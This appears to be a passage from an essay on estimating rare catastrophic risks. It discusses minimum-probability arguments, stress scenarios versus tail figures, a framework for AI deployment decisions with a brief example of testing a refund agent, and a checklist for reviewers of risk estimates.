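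Critics object that anyone can cite possible error to justify a minimum probability for any claim. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, describes people who feel too uncertain to assign a probability below one in a million, and then conclude that a gift to a charity claiming to save 10⁵⁰ lives is worth at least 10⁴⁴ lives. Such a minimum can't apply to every claim, because two million mutually exclusive outcomes would have a total probability of at least 2. Karnofsky prefers to combine several models and give the more uncertain ones less weight. This makes sense for an inflated promise, but for a rare hazard the most uncertain model may be the only one that includes the largest losses.

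Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, calls the problem a "naming game". He gives the example of a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and argues that extreme claims deserve a higher probability only if someone gives substantial reasons for them. Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, replies that people disagree about which claims are implausible at the outset, so neither side can treat its own starting probabilities as the default.

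Ord and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that, without a plausible mechanism for harm, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel.

The equation follows from the rules of probability, so the disagreement is over P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. An assessor should give a reason for that value, such as a known mechanism, a rival model that fits the data or the record of similar calculations. Nuclear engineering has such a record, and by the count discussed earlier, core melts not caused by human error were more than eight times as frequent as engineers had calculated. Raising a new estimate of the same kind by a similar factor is much easier to defend than setting a minimum of one in a million for every risk.

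### Stress scenarios and the need for a number

An assessor can also decline to give a tail figure, such as the loss that a company should expect to exceed in only one year out of 100. *R-BED* (Srivastava, November 2026), a framework for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, permits a tail figure only where a "defensible loss distribution" exists. Where none exists, the assessor reports bounds and *stress scenarios*, which are severe but plausible events with their assumptions written out. The assessor asks whether the system and the organization could withstand each event, which doesn't require knowing its probability.

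The framework also requires a report to give an upper limit for every remaining risk or state explicitly that no estimate is possible, rather than implying that the risk is zero by leaving it out. Srivastava gives the example of a hypothetical AI agent that handles refunds. The tester decides in advance to accept a failure rate of at most 10 percent. After 25 unsuccessful attempts to force an oversized refund, the upper limit is still 13.7 percent, so the result is inconclusive. After 60 unsuccessful attempts, the limit falls to 6 percent and the agent passes. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions.

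Under this rule, the operator would not report a probability for a billion-dollar loss, because its two fitted curves disagree too widely. It could instead describe the scenario in which a faulty update costs thirty customers 10 million dollars each, or 300 million in total. If its cash and insurance cover only 200 million dollars, it couldn't pay the full amount, and it can find this out without agreeing on how likely the scenario is.

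However, an operator can't work out from stress scenarios how much to spend on prevention. Deciding which scenarios are plausible also takes a rough judgment of probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that such judgments are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. Its example is the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers warned against without any large statistical trials to draw on. On this view, decision-makers must work with imprecise and contested probabilities from experts.

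A decision-maker often doesn't need one exact number. Suppose a measure would halve the operator's expected harm, and the operator is willing to pay up to three times the benefit, as under the British rule of thumb for risks to workers. The lower limit on expected harm would justify spending about 6 million dollars a year, the lognormal estimate 40 million, and the power law 189 million. A measure that costs 5 million a year is worth buying under all three figures. One that costs 100 million is worth buying only under the power law, so the operator should be open about which curve it chooses. Stress scenarios are better for checking whether the operator could survive a large loss, while conditional estimates are better for deciding what to spend.

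### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can test an estimate with the questions below. An answer in the right-hand column is a reason to reject the estimate as stated, though its author may be able to repair it by adding a condition or withdrawing a figure. The operator's naive estimate of 30 million dollars a year fails the fourth question.

| Question | Answer that should cause rejection |
|---|---|
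| What is the exposure, and how accurately does anyone know it? | "We know the number of incidents but not the amount of use." |
| How many separate causes produced the incidents? | "We counted every incident as independent without checking." |
| Could an incident have destroyed its own record? | "We collected data only from companies that are still trading." |
| What limits the contribution of very large losses? | "Nothing, but the average has been stable." |
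| What evidence supports that limit? | "A test on the same few incidents didn't reject it." |
| What does the figure become under another condition that fits as well? | "We tried only one curve." |
| What kind of loss could be missing from the record, and how large would it have to be to double the estimate? | "Nothing like that has ever happened." |
| Did you choose the thresholds before seeing the data? | "We set the limit just above the largest loss." |
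| How does δ compare with the risk you report? | "The risk is one in a million, with 95 percent confidence," from someone who treats a failed guarantee as the worst case. |
| Who has checked the argument independently? | "Nobody, but the calculated risk is one in a billion." |
| What does a zero in the results mean? | "We saw no failures, so the risk is zero." |
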